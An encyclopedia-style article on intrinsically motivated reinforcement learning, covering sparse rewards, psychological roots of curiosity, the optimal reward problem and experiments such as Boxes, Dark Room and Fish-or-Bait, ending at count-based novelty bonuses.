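# Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning

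## Reward in reinforcement learning and what makes a reward intrinsic

Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning is a machine learning approach that rewards an artificial agent for things such as reaching new situations, improving its predictions or gaining control over its surroundings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward that its designer has tied to a task, for example one point for winning a game. Intrinsic rewards either supplement this task reward or replace it. Researchers use them to make agents explore when task rewards are rare, and to have agents build up knowledge and skills before their next task has been chosen. The name comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome such as a prize or a high grade.

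### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might include its position, its battery charge and the location of the dirt. Its actions are moves across the floor, and it might receive a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of this number a critic, because it only scores what the agent did and doesn't tell the agent what it should have done, as a teacher would.

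The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed. "If the floor here is dirty, clean it, otherwise move forward" is a policy, though a poor one. The return is the total reward the agent collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

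A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which may mean giving up reward now for more later, as when the robot stops cleaning to recharge.

A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on. A bare patch of floor next to a heap of dirt has a high value even though standing on it earns nothing. Many algorithms also learn a value for each action in each state, written $Q$. Under the best policy these values satisfy

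$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a)\right],$$

which means that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. Algorithms use this relation to pass reward backwards, from the place where it arrived to the actions that led there. Barto gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. An early move that prepares a much later advance scores nothing when the program makes it, but the learned value of the position goes up, and the rise acts as an immediate reward for the move.

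### Why sparse reward is hard

All of this assumes that the agent sometimes receives a nonzero reward. When the task reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, undirected trial and error may never find one.

Researchers illustrate the problem with a combination lock that has 20 positions in a row and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent does not know which is which. It earns a reward only when it gets past the last position. An agent that presses at random succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$ per attempt, so it needs about a million attempts on average. Most attempts end after a press or two, so the total is about 2.1 million presses. Each extra position doubles the number of attempts, and a lock with 40 positions would take about a trillion.

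The value function does not help here, because every reward before the first success is zero, so every estimate is equally uninformative and there is nothing to pass backwards. But a person who wrote down which button moved them forward at each position would make at most 20 mistakes and open the lock within 230 presses. They would be using the observation that a press has brought them somewhere new. The task reward does not reflect that observation, but an intrinsic reward for reaching new positions would.

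*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents a version of the lock in which a wrong action ends the episode, and compares it with simpler problems in which each choice is rewarded immediately. A crude strategy called ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best but with a small probability ε takes a random one, works tolerably on the simpler problems. On the lock, its losses grow exponentially with the lock's length, because a learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess all the right actions in a single episode. *TorsionNet* (2020) likewise states that random exploration needs on the order of $2^T$ samples on a lock of $T$ steps. It also describes how random exploration becomes feasible if someone supplies a series of locks of growing length and the agent carries over what it learns from each to the next. The number of samples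 needed then grows roughly as $T^3$.

Rewards along the way can mislead an agent. *PC-PG* (2020) tests agents on two long locks side by side, where each correct step brings a small penalty and a step into a dead end brings none. An agent that follows the rewards it can see learns to enter a dead end quickly. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, but the agent can't tell which is which at the start, so after opening one it still has reason to try the other.

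Real benchmarks have the same structure. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe it, the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit. The usual remedy is for the designer to add intermediate rewards by hand. Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often introduces errors. It can also be circular: to reward a robot at every step for getting nearer its destination, the designer must already be able to compute the shortest path, which is the navigation problem itself. (One restricted form of added reward, potential-based shaping, at least leaves the best policies unchanged.)

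### Where reward signals come from

The reinforcement learning framework already allows for an agent with motives of its own, although the usual diagram seems to make every reward external by placing the critic in the environment, outside the agent. Barto, Singh and Chentanez redrew the diagram to show this in their 2004 paper *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*.

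They first observed that the theory's "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot. Everything else is the agent's environment, which they divided in two. The external environment is the world outside the organism. The internal environment is everything inside the organism except the learning component, including the muscles, the systems that monitor blood sugar and the like, the memories and accumulated knowledge, and the critic. When the learning component decides to move, the muscles turn that decision into an action. Similarly, a pat on the head affects learning only after the internal environment has turned it into a reward signal. Barto adds the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between a reward, which is an object or event that an animal comes back for, and a reward signal, which the reward neurons in its brain produce. The number that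 the theory calls reward corresponds to the signal.

So all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those for food. Barto and colleagues accept that in this sense "all reward is intrinsic", so where a reward arises can't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues strengthened this point by noting that both kinds of motivation depend on both the animal's internal environment and its external one. For example, an animal's fullness affects how rewarding it finds food, and the reward it gets from a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle.

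In their 2008 paper *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan make the same distinction with three children doing homework. The first child works to escape punishment, a motive that is both external and extrinsic. The second works because it will help him get the job he dreams of. His motive is internal, since nobody is pressing him, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves another goal. Only the third child, who enjoys the mathematics, is intrinsically motivated.

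In the redrawn diagram, the robot's memory and predictions belong to the learning component's environment, so a reward function may depend on them. A reward for surprise, for instance, depends on a record of what the robot expected. Standard learning algorithms can use such a reward without modification because it is still a number at each step. Barto notes that the learning component does not have complete control over its own reward, since the critic stays outside it.

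### What psychologists found

The name and much of the rationale for intrinsic reward come from a dispute in mid-century psychology. Clark Hull's drive theory, set out in the 1940s and early 1950s, held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs. In this theory, a deficit such as hunger creates a drive, behaviour that reduces the drive is reinforced, and a neutral stimulus that regularly precedes the reduction becomes rewarding itself, a process called secondary reinforcement. By this account, an animal explores because exploring has previously led to food or relieved some other need.

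Several findings did not fit. Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at a complicated mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food or water for it. According to later historians of the field, Harlow's work that year was the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation". Other experimenters found that hungry rats would, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before eating, that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a new place, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window.

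A defender of Hull could reply that all these animals had learned to associate exploration with food. Singh and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploration and feeding can have coincided often enough to build a strong association. Also, a secondary reinforcer extinguishes, or loses its power, unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals even when no primary reward follows. The second piece of evidence seems stronger because it does not depend on guesses about what an infant has had time to learn. Everyone in the dispute agreed that exploration helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether each animal learns to find it rewarding or evolution has built the reward in. The evidence favours evolution.

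Harlow added a manipulation drive to Hull's list, and others proposed drives to explore and to be active. Robert White objected in 1959 that these hardly resembled drives. They do not arise from a bodily deficit and have no clear point of satisfaction, and an increase in one of them can be rewarding, as when an animal seeks novelty. He grouped them under a need for competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment. Daniel Berlyne identified novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as the properties that make a stimulus interesting. He thought moderate levels were the most attractive, because completely familiar stimuli are boring and completely strange ones are unpleasant.

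A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise suggests that the amount of complexity an animal prefers changes as it learns. They put rats in a runway shaped like a figure eight. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look nearly constant to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, and the opposite shift was rare. When the experimenters compared horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats shifted towards the stripes, so the direction of the stripes did not explain the change. The rats seemed to seek slightly more complexity than they had become used to. A fixed reward for one kind of stimulus could not reproduce this, which is why many later computational signals depend on the agent's own history.

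Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic reward as primary, so it is part of the reward function from the start, and the value function learns to predict it just as it learns to predict task reward. Their reason comes from psychology, where the evidence undermines the explanation of curiosity as secondary reinforcement. Secondary reinforcement corresponds to the value function, which can make unrewarded steps attractive but is itself a learned prediction of reward. In the combination lock, a value function that learns only from task reward stays flat until the lock opens, while a reward for new positions arrives on the first correct press.

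An intrinsic reward can change which policy is best because it is part of the reward function. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005), Barto and Şimşek warned that an agent may neglect the task to pursue its intrinsic goals, and suggested making intrinsic rewards fade with time.

### From AM to the playroom

Programs with something like curiosity are older than the phrase "intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning". Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1976 program for making discoveries in mathematics, used hand-written rules about what is interesting to decide where to search next. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into reinforcement learning by adding a component that predicts what the agent will observe and rewarding the agent for changes in that component's errors. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that this agent earns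 reward for improving its predictions, not for predictions that are already correct. Schmidhuber thought the mechanism that learned ordinary goals could also produce curiosity and boredom, without a separate one. Also in 1991, Richard Sutton proposed an "exploration bonus", which is another form of intrinsic reward.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004), a companion to the paper that redrew the diagram, criticizes the usual practice of writing a new reward function for each problem, such as 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss. In effect, designers build a new motivational system every time, whereas an animal takes the same one from problem to problem. The researchers combined a general-purpose reward of this kind with then-recent methods for learning reusable skills, and tested the result in a simulated playroom. Schmidhuber had already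 shown how to reward curiosity. They added the claim that such rewards could lead an agent to build up skills for tasks it had not yet met.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

If "intrinsic" does not mean "internal", it needs some other definition, and the literature has at least three in circulation.

Under one definition, from Barto and Şimşek, a reward is extrinsic if its function is specific to one problem, and intrinsic if someone designed it to help with learning across a wide class of problems.

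Intrinsic motivation can also be defined by how the reward is computed. Oudeyer and Kaplan, following Berlyne, call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, regardless of their meaning. This includes searching for surprising situations but not searching for food, which depends on one particular signal meaning hunger. Aubret and colleagues similarly define an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience.

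Under the remaining definition, a reward is intrinsic because of what it does for learning. Singh and colleagues judge a whole reward function by how well an agent that learns from it performs, and call the best one the optimal reward function. In their view, eating and playing both earn reward because both contribute to success, but play contributes less directly and less certainly. They conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum from direct to indirect, with no sharp boundary between them.

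For many signals the choice of definition makes no difference. It does for the cases in the middle of this table.

| The agent earns reward for | Independent of the task? | Computed from what the agent has experienced or knows? | Given for its effect on learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| winning at backgammon | no | no | no |
| recharging a low battery | yes | no | no |
| moving closer to a goal the designer has located | no | no | yes |
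| staying among things it already predicts well | yes | yes | no |
| improving its predictions | yes | yes | yes |

Battery level most often causes confusion because it is plainly part of the robot's own state. Barto distinguishes the informational side of the internal environment (memories, beliefs, expectations) from its vegetative side, which includes battery level. The signals that researchers usually call intrinsic draw on the informational side. Rewards that a search procedure has tuned for one designer's task are also hard to classify, because they depend on that task but exist only for their effect on learning. The most useful definition is therefore a loose one. An intrinsic reward is a reward for something other than success at the task, usually computed from the agent's own history or knowledge.

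### Kinds of intrinsic reward

In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that psychologists' accounts of intrinsic motivation were too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent, and offered a formal typology instead. Their 2008 paper organises the typology by which things the robot compares with each other.

Knowledge-based rewards compare what happens with what the robot's model of the world predicted. The simplest is $r = C\,(1 - P(e))$, where $P(e)$ is the robot's current estimate of the probability of event $e$ and $C$ is a constant. An event with an estimated probability of 0.01 gives a reward of $0.99C$, and one with an estimated probability of 0.5 gives $0.5C$. Other formulas in this class reward prediction errors, decreases in those errors, or decreases in the robot's overall uncertainty. Inverting the prediction-error formula gives a reward for familiarity.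 Oudeyer and Kaplan still count this reward as intrinsic, although it typically does not make a robot explore.

Competence-based rewards depend on how close the robot comes to a goal it has set itself. They can favour the goals the robot is worst at, or those where it is improving fastest. Competence can differ from knowledge, because a robot may predict a situation well without being able to change it. Morphological rewards, the third class, compare signals that arrive at the same moment, for example by rewarding synchronised movement and sound. They use no learned model, so they usually stay the same as the robot learns, while knowledge-based and competence-based rewards change.

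Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future observations. It fits awkwardly in this scheme because it measures control, but Oudeyer and Kaplan class it under knowledge since its formula comes from information theory. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, instead sort recent methods into surprise, novelty and skill learning. Researchers also disagree on a more substantive question, whether intrinsic motivation is ultimately for prediction or control. Schmidhuber takes its purpose to be improving a predictive model. Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it serves control. People cannot change the weather, for example, but a forecast lets them bring an umbrella. He left the question open and doubted that any single principle would cover every case.

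Sorting the signals by what the agent is rewarded for avoids most of these difficulties and gives three families. The agent receives novelty rewards for reaching states it has seldom or never visited. It receives control rewards for influencing what happens next and for skill in bringing about chosen results. It receives knowledge rewards for surprise, for better predictions or for information about how the environment works.

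## Choosing a reward by how well the agent ends up doing

A designer can tell whether one of these rewards helps by measuring how well an agent that learns from it performs. This idea goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). The agent learns from the reward for its whole lifetime, and the designer then scores the reward using a separate measure, such as how much the agent ate.

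Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one function both to score the agent's behaviour for the designer and to supply the signal from which the agent learns. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. A reward for wins arrives once per game, so the program may learn faster if it is also rewarded for taking the opponent's queen. The designer still doesn't care about queens, but has given the program a goal of its own in the hope that it will win more often.

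### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues state the problem with four ingredients:

- an agent $A$, complete with its learning algorithm, memory and senses, but without a reward function
- a set $R_A$ of candidate reward functions, which may depend on anything in the agent's history of observations and actions
- a probability distribution $P$ over the environments in which the agent might find itself
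- a fitness function $F$, which assigns a number to a whole lifetime $h$. This is the designer's objective or, for an animal, its reproductive success.

The optimal reward function is then

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big].$$

To evaluate one candidate $r_A$, we draw an environment $E$ from $P$, let the agent learn in it for one lifetime with that reward, and compute the fitness of that lifetime. Chance affects both the draw and the lifetime, so we repeat this many times and average the results. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average.

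The formula contains two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent looks for a good policy during its lifetime, guided only by its reward. In the outer search, evolution or a designer looks for a good reward function, guided only by fitness. A reward function has to serve in every environment that $P$ can produce, so it can build in only what those environments share, including the agent itself, and the agent has to learn the rest. For example, if food always comes in boxes but the boxes are in different places, the reward can favour boxes, but each agent must learn where its own boxes are.

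Singh and colleagues require the candidates to include a fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for whatever raises its fitness. The best candidate therefore can't score lower than the fitness-based reward. This follows from the definition, so it is not evidence for curiosity or play. It also applies only to the best candidate, and an intrinsic reward that someone picks by hand can easily do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments can show how much better the best candidate scores and what it rewards.

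### Opening boxes before there is any food

The Boxes experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners contain a box, so there are six possible environments, and the boxes stay in place throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. When the agent opens a box, it is half open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes unless the agent eats during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and then contains food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. Otherwise, the agent is hungry.

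The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of $Q$ values and makes a small correction to one entry after each step. The agent picks actions ε-greedily.

The candidate rewards could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 of them, with values between −1 and 1. They tested each candidate with several learning and exploration rates and kept the best result, so a poor choice of rates is unlikely to explain the differences between candidates.

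The experiment had two versions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first 10,000. The best reward beat the best fitness-based reward in both.

| What the agent receives | Constant, best | Constant, best fitness-based | Step, best | Step, best fitness-based |
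|---|---|---|---|---|
| satiated | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hungry, a box half open | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| hungry, no box half open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives the agent a positive reward for opening a box. In the step condition, it only penalizes a hungry agent less, by 0.01 on a step with a half-open box compared with 0.05 on any other step. That 0.04 difference still makes opening boxes the most attractive thing to do when there is nothing to eat.

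The small penalties for hunger also make the agent explore. Its values start near zero, so once everything it has tried has led to a penalty, whatever it hasn't tried looks better. The best fitness-based rewards encourage exploration in the same way. Singh and colleagues report that the best reward beat fitness-based rewards without a hunger penalty by a much larger margin than it beat these. So the best reward's advantage in the main comparison is over a fitness-based reward that already encourages some exploration.

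Opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps doesn't raise fitness at the time, but it teaches the agent where its boxes are, how to get from one to the other and how to open them. An agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 at every step of this period whatever it does, so nothing marks out the boxes as worth visiting. The difference shows in the fitness curves after step 10,000. With the best reward, fitness climbs at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appears. With the fitness-based reward it climbs slowly at first and then faster, because the agent still has to discover that boxes lead to food. (Potential-based shaping, whose influence wears off as the agent learns, would help here only if it lasted until the food came.)

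Agents with the best reward run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly wait beside one box for it to close. That wait takes about ten steps, longer than the average walk to the other box, because the researchers chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. Agents with some other candidate rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat, so a good reward for play has to be small enough that the agent still eats.

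### A forager that cannot see its food

The second experiment in the same paper handicaps the agent in a different way, by letting it see a worm only when it is standing on the same square. A 3 × 3 grid is divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This agent plans using a model of the world, which it builds by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. At every step, it takes the action that is best according to the model. It treats its location, its hunger and whether a worm is present as the complete state, but where the worm can be also depends on where the agent has recently looked.

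The candidate rewards combine two features with adjustable weights. One is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is inverse recency,

$$\phi_c = 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. An action that it took 2 steps ago scores 0.5, and one that it took 100 steps ago scores 0.99. The score recovers as time passes, so the agent never runs out of things to explore. That suits an environment where the food keeps moving.

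The search gave eating a weight of 0.147 and inverse recency a weight of 0.989. An action that the agent has not taken for 100 steps therefore earns 0.98, more than six times what eating adds. Lifetimes lasted 10,000 steps, and the averages over 200 environments were:

| Reward | Worms eaten per lifetime |
|---|---|
| fitness-based | 1.09 |
| none (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| best found | 408.7 |

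The agent whose reward matched the objective exactly did far worse than one that moved at random. Before it finds its first worm, all its options look equally worthless, so it also moves at random. After the first worm, its model contains a route to food. The model can't represent that a corridor where the agent has just eaten must be empty, so it still assigns that spot some chance of a worm. Each failed visit lowers the estimate without bringing it to zero. Untried actions look worse because the model assumes they change nothing. The agent therefore keeps returning to the same empty corner, which is why its average is barely above one.

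The agent with the best reward has the same faulty model, but it gets little reward for going back to a square it has just left, and the reward for neglected actions grows until it outweighs the imaginary food. The agent therefore sweeps the corridors systematically, which is also why it beats random wandering. Sorg later compared it, in runs of 200,000 steps, with an agent that tracks which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The agent without this tracking ate about 65% as many worms, so the reward made up for much of the model's faults but not all of them.

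### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In both experiments the agent can't find the best policy, in Boxes because its life is short and in the foraging task because its model leaves out part of the state. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued more generally that a reward that differs from the designer's objective helps because the agent is limited, and that the kind of limit determines which reward will help.

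Sorg points out in his thesis that an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's objective will usually be bad at maximising other things too. An alternative reward therefore helps only if this particular agent can pursue it well and doing so also serves the objective.

#### Planning depth

One of Sorg's experiments directly varies a limit on the agent, the number of steps it can plan ahead. It uses the corridor grid again, but now the agent can see the worm. From the worst position, the agent needs to look 8 steps ahead to reach food. If the worm lies beyond its planning depth, every action looks equally good and it picks one at random. Sorg searched for the best combination of eating and inverse recency at each depth from 0 to 9, then tested those combinations for 200,000 steps.

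At depth 0, the best reward has no advantage over the fitness-based reward because the agent doesn't plan and acts randomly under any reward. It has no advantage at depths 8 and 9 either, because the agent with the fitness-based reward already behaves optimally. At the depths in between, the best reward helps considerably because it leads the agent to search systematically, rather than wander randomly, until the worm comes within range. In some cases, an agent with the best reward did as well as or better than a fitness-based agent that could plan two steps further.

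The gap's disappearance at depth 8 illustrates a general result. An agent with no limits would score as high as possible on the designer's objective if given that objective as its reward, so no other reward could do better. Such an agent would not even need an exploration bonus. It would know only what it had learned from experience, but it could calculate how much it would learn from each possible experiment and how useful that knowledge would be later, and would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. This calculation is intractable in general, as Sorg notes, so a reward for exploring serves as a substitute.

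#### Model error

The other experiment from the thesis calls for a reward that looks like the opposite of curiosity. In the Dark Room environment, a worm appears in one of two corners, and the shortest path between them crosses a dark room made up of two squares that the agent's location sensor can't tell apart. An agent with the fitness-based reward goes in, comes out on the side where it entered, and tries again, because its model predicts some chance of coming out on the other side.

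Sorg added a feature that measures how badly the model has been predicting each kind of step. It averages recent signed errors and then squares the average, so ordinary randomness mostly cancels out. For example, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the event happens nine times in ten, the errors are +0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which add up to zero. When the model's probability is wrong, the errors don't fully cancel, and the feature picks up what remains.

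The best reward had weights of −0.963 on this feature, 0.267 on eating and 0.047 on a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. The bonus is included because a new agent has a bad model of everything and might otherwise avoid the experience that would improve the model. With this reward, the agent avoids the dark room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the fitness-based agent and 0.0903 for the best possible policy that avoids the room.

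A reward for prediction error would have sent this agent into the dark room again and again. Whether an agent should seek out or avoid what it can't predict depends on whether it can learn to predict it.

#### Lifetime

The length of an agent's life can also be a limit, and the best reward may then contradict the designer's own preferences. In an environment Sorg calls Fish-or-Bait, the designer values eating a worm at 0.04 and eating a fish at 1. Worms are easy to find and eat, but to get a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it as bait. A Q-learning agent takes about 12,000 steps to master this.

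Sorg searched for the best reward function at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. In lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit from it. The best reward function at these lifetimes gives a high reward for eating worms and a negative one for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps onwards, it gives a high reward for eating fish and a negative one for eating worms, which the agent needs as bait. If the reward function has to rank fish above worms, as the designer does, agents do not switch to fishing until lifetimes reach about 40,000 steps. A reward function found by such a search is therefore a poor guide to what the designer wants.

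#### A parallel from economics

Two economists had reached a related conclusion about people. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why humans enjoy things like food and sex when evolution selects only for descendants. In their model, an individual decides once whether to accept an option, such as food that is risky to obtain. It will survive to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. It has to estimate both from noisy signals, and a single rule converts all signals into estimates $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$. Success is worth 1 to the individual, and evolution may attach an extra utility $y$ to the act of accepting. The individual accepts when

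$$y + \hat{p} - \hat{q} > 0.$$

If the individual processes its information flawlessly, the best value of $y$ is zero, and utility should depend only on success. Apart from coincidences, zero is best only in this case.

One of their examples gives the individual perfect information about $p$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true $q$ is always 1/3, but the individual's signal about $q$ is pure noise over the same range, and the individual treats it as accurate. When the two estimates are equal, accepting is better by 1/6 on average, but the individual doesn't know this. Evolution does best to set $y$ to 1/3, which amounts to a liking for food.

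The extra utility corrects a mistake, and its size depends on the mistakes the individual makes when it is close to indifferent. The act's importance for survival does not determine it. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that courtship needs no utility of its own if an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it. They assume that evolution can adjust tastes much more easily than it can instil knowledge. Their individual never learns, so the model does not cover rewards that help the agent by promoting learning, as the reward for opening boxes does. But it independently supports the main point of the bounded-agent account, with a proof where Sorg and colleagues mostly have simulations.

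### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic rewards form a continuum

Singh and colleagues, and likewise Barto and colleagues, base their continuum from direct to indirect rewards on experiments like these.

The Boxes results fit this view in two ways. A single search with a single criterion produced the reward values for both eating and opening boxes, and nothing in the resulting table marks either as a different kind of reward. An act's place on the scale can also change with the environment. Opening a box can lead to food on the next step in the constant condition, but in the step condition the first meal may be thousands of steps away.

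The researchers' own labels fit less well. Their 2009 paper includes an experiment with food in one corner of the grid and water in another. Only eating raises fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent 0.04 less reward per step when it was also thirsty. Singh and colleagues call this an extrinsic reward for water, and the reward for opening boxes an intrinsic one. Judged by directness, the reward for opening boxes should be the more extrinsic of the two, at least in the constant condition, where the agent eats immediately after opening a box. After a drink, it must first cross the grid to reach the food. The labels seem instead to follow the ordinary distinction between bodily needs and play.

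Inverse recency poses another problem for the continuum, since it depends on a record of the agent's past and a reward for eating does not. Singh and colleagues reply that depending on such a record is typical of intrinsic rewards but doesn't define them. An agent has its memory and other internal machinery in every environment, so a search for rewards that work everywhere will often use them. This explains the pattern well, but the distinction is still usable, because anyone can check whether a reward is computed from the agent's history, and the answer doesn't depend on how directly the behaviour contributes to fitness. The continuum claim is a convincing account of what rewards are for, but it does not show that other ways of separating intrinsic from extrinsic rewards are mistaken.

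### Whether the definition excludes anything

Sorg presents the framework's breadth as an advantage, although counting any reward that raises fitness as good may seem to accept everything and explain nothing. Shaping rewards, curiosity and exploration bonuses might each be the solution for some agent in some environment, and the framework gives researchers a common standard for comparing them. However, the definition alone does not imply that agents should be curious. In the Dark Room, for example, they should mostly avoid surprises.

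The claim that a particular limit calls for a particular reward is stronger, and it could turn out to be false. Sorg tested it on a small scale by moving agents from the Dark Room to Windy World, an environment where a fan blows the agent back in a way that its model can't represent. Agents with the Dark Room reward earned 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0806 for agents with a reward he had tuned for Windy World and 0.0335 for agents with the fitness-based reward. A reward designed for one case of a modelling failure thus worked almost as well in another case as a reward tuned for it, although the two environments are similar and the same person built both.

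A better reason to be cautious about the word "emergent", which Singh and colleagues use for the rewards their searches found, is that the researchers chose what the candidate rewards could depend on. They included the state of the boxes so that a reward for playing with them would be possible, and inverse recency because they expected systematic exploration to help. The results are still informative, because the search could have given these features no weight. But the search only set the weights on features that people had supplied, which is much easier than coming up with a feature like inverse recency.

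The water experiment also shows that those weights may need to be precise. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the best fitness-based reward, and outside that range agents could drink enough but eat too little. A designer who chooses the right feature but the wrong weight may therefore do worse than one who leaves the feature out.

### What the search costs

Singh and colleagues say that finding the optimal reward function is usually intractable, and that they settled for a good one. Testing each of the 54,000 candidates over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps still takes 108 billion simulated steps, even for a grid of only 36 squares and a single choice of learning and exploration rates. An agent with a small fraction of that experience could have learned the task from the fitness-based reward. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh replaced exhaustive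 search with a gradient method that improves the reward while the agent is running.

Even a search that needs less computation uses computing time that the agent could spend on planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two claims. Weak mitigation means that a better reward than the designer's objective exists, regardless of how it is found. Strong mitigation means that the agent still does better when the computing time used by the search is counted. The experiments with boxes and worms establish only weak mitigation.

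To test the stronger claim, Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts that share a fixed amount of computing time per decision. One part chooses actions, and the other tracks the task reward and adjusts the reward the first part receives. They compared these nested agents with ordinary ones that spend all their computing time planning for the task reward.

In a small foraging environment, the nested agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to plan more deeply with the original reward, and an ordinary agent that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally. The bounded-agent account predicts this pattern because a special reward helps less as the agent's limits loosen, and the time spent finding one reduces that benefit further.

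The approach also worked in the board game Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions. Searching for a reward nearly doubled the computation time at the largest planning settings, but the nested agents still won more when time per move was equal. The rewards were weights on the board's 64 squares. These are closer to rules of thumb about good positions than to curiosity, so the Othello result is better evidence for searching for rewards than for intrinsic motivation.

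The search can also fail. In a simulated taxi task, no single reward from the available set helped much, and the nested agent did well only when it could switch rewards according to the taxi's situation. This advantage disappeared when the action-choosing part had to learn its model of the world at the same time. Bratman and colleagues suggest that this happened because the action-choosing part kept changing while the reward-choosing part was trying to learn about it.

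All these tests count the whole effort of the search against one agent. Even a large search may be worthwhile if many agents can use the result, or if one agent can use it for a long time. Evolution is an example, since each animal inherits rewards that were found over earlier generations.

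## Rewards for novelty

The oldest way to reward novelty is to count visits. If an agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, it receives a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where the designer chooses the constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. The inverse-recency reward in the foraging experiment recovered when the agent stayed away from a place, but this one only ever shrinks.

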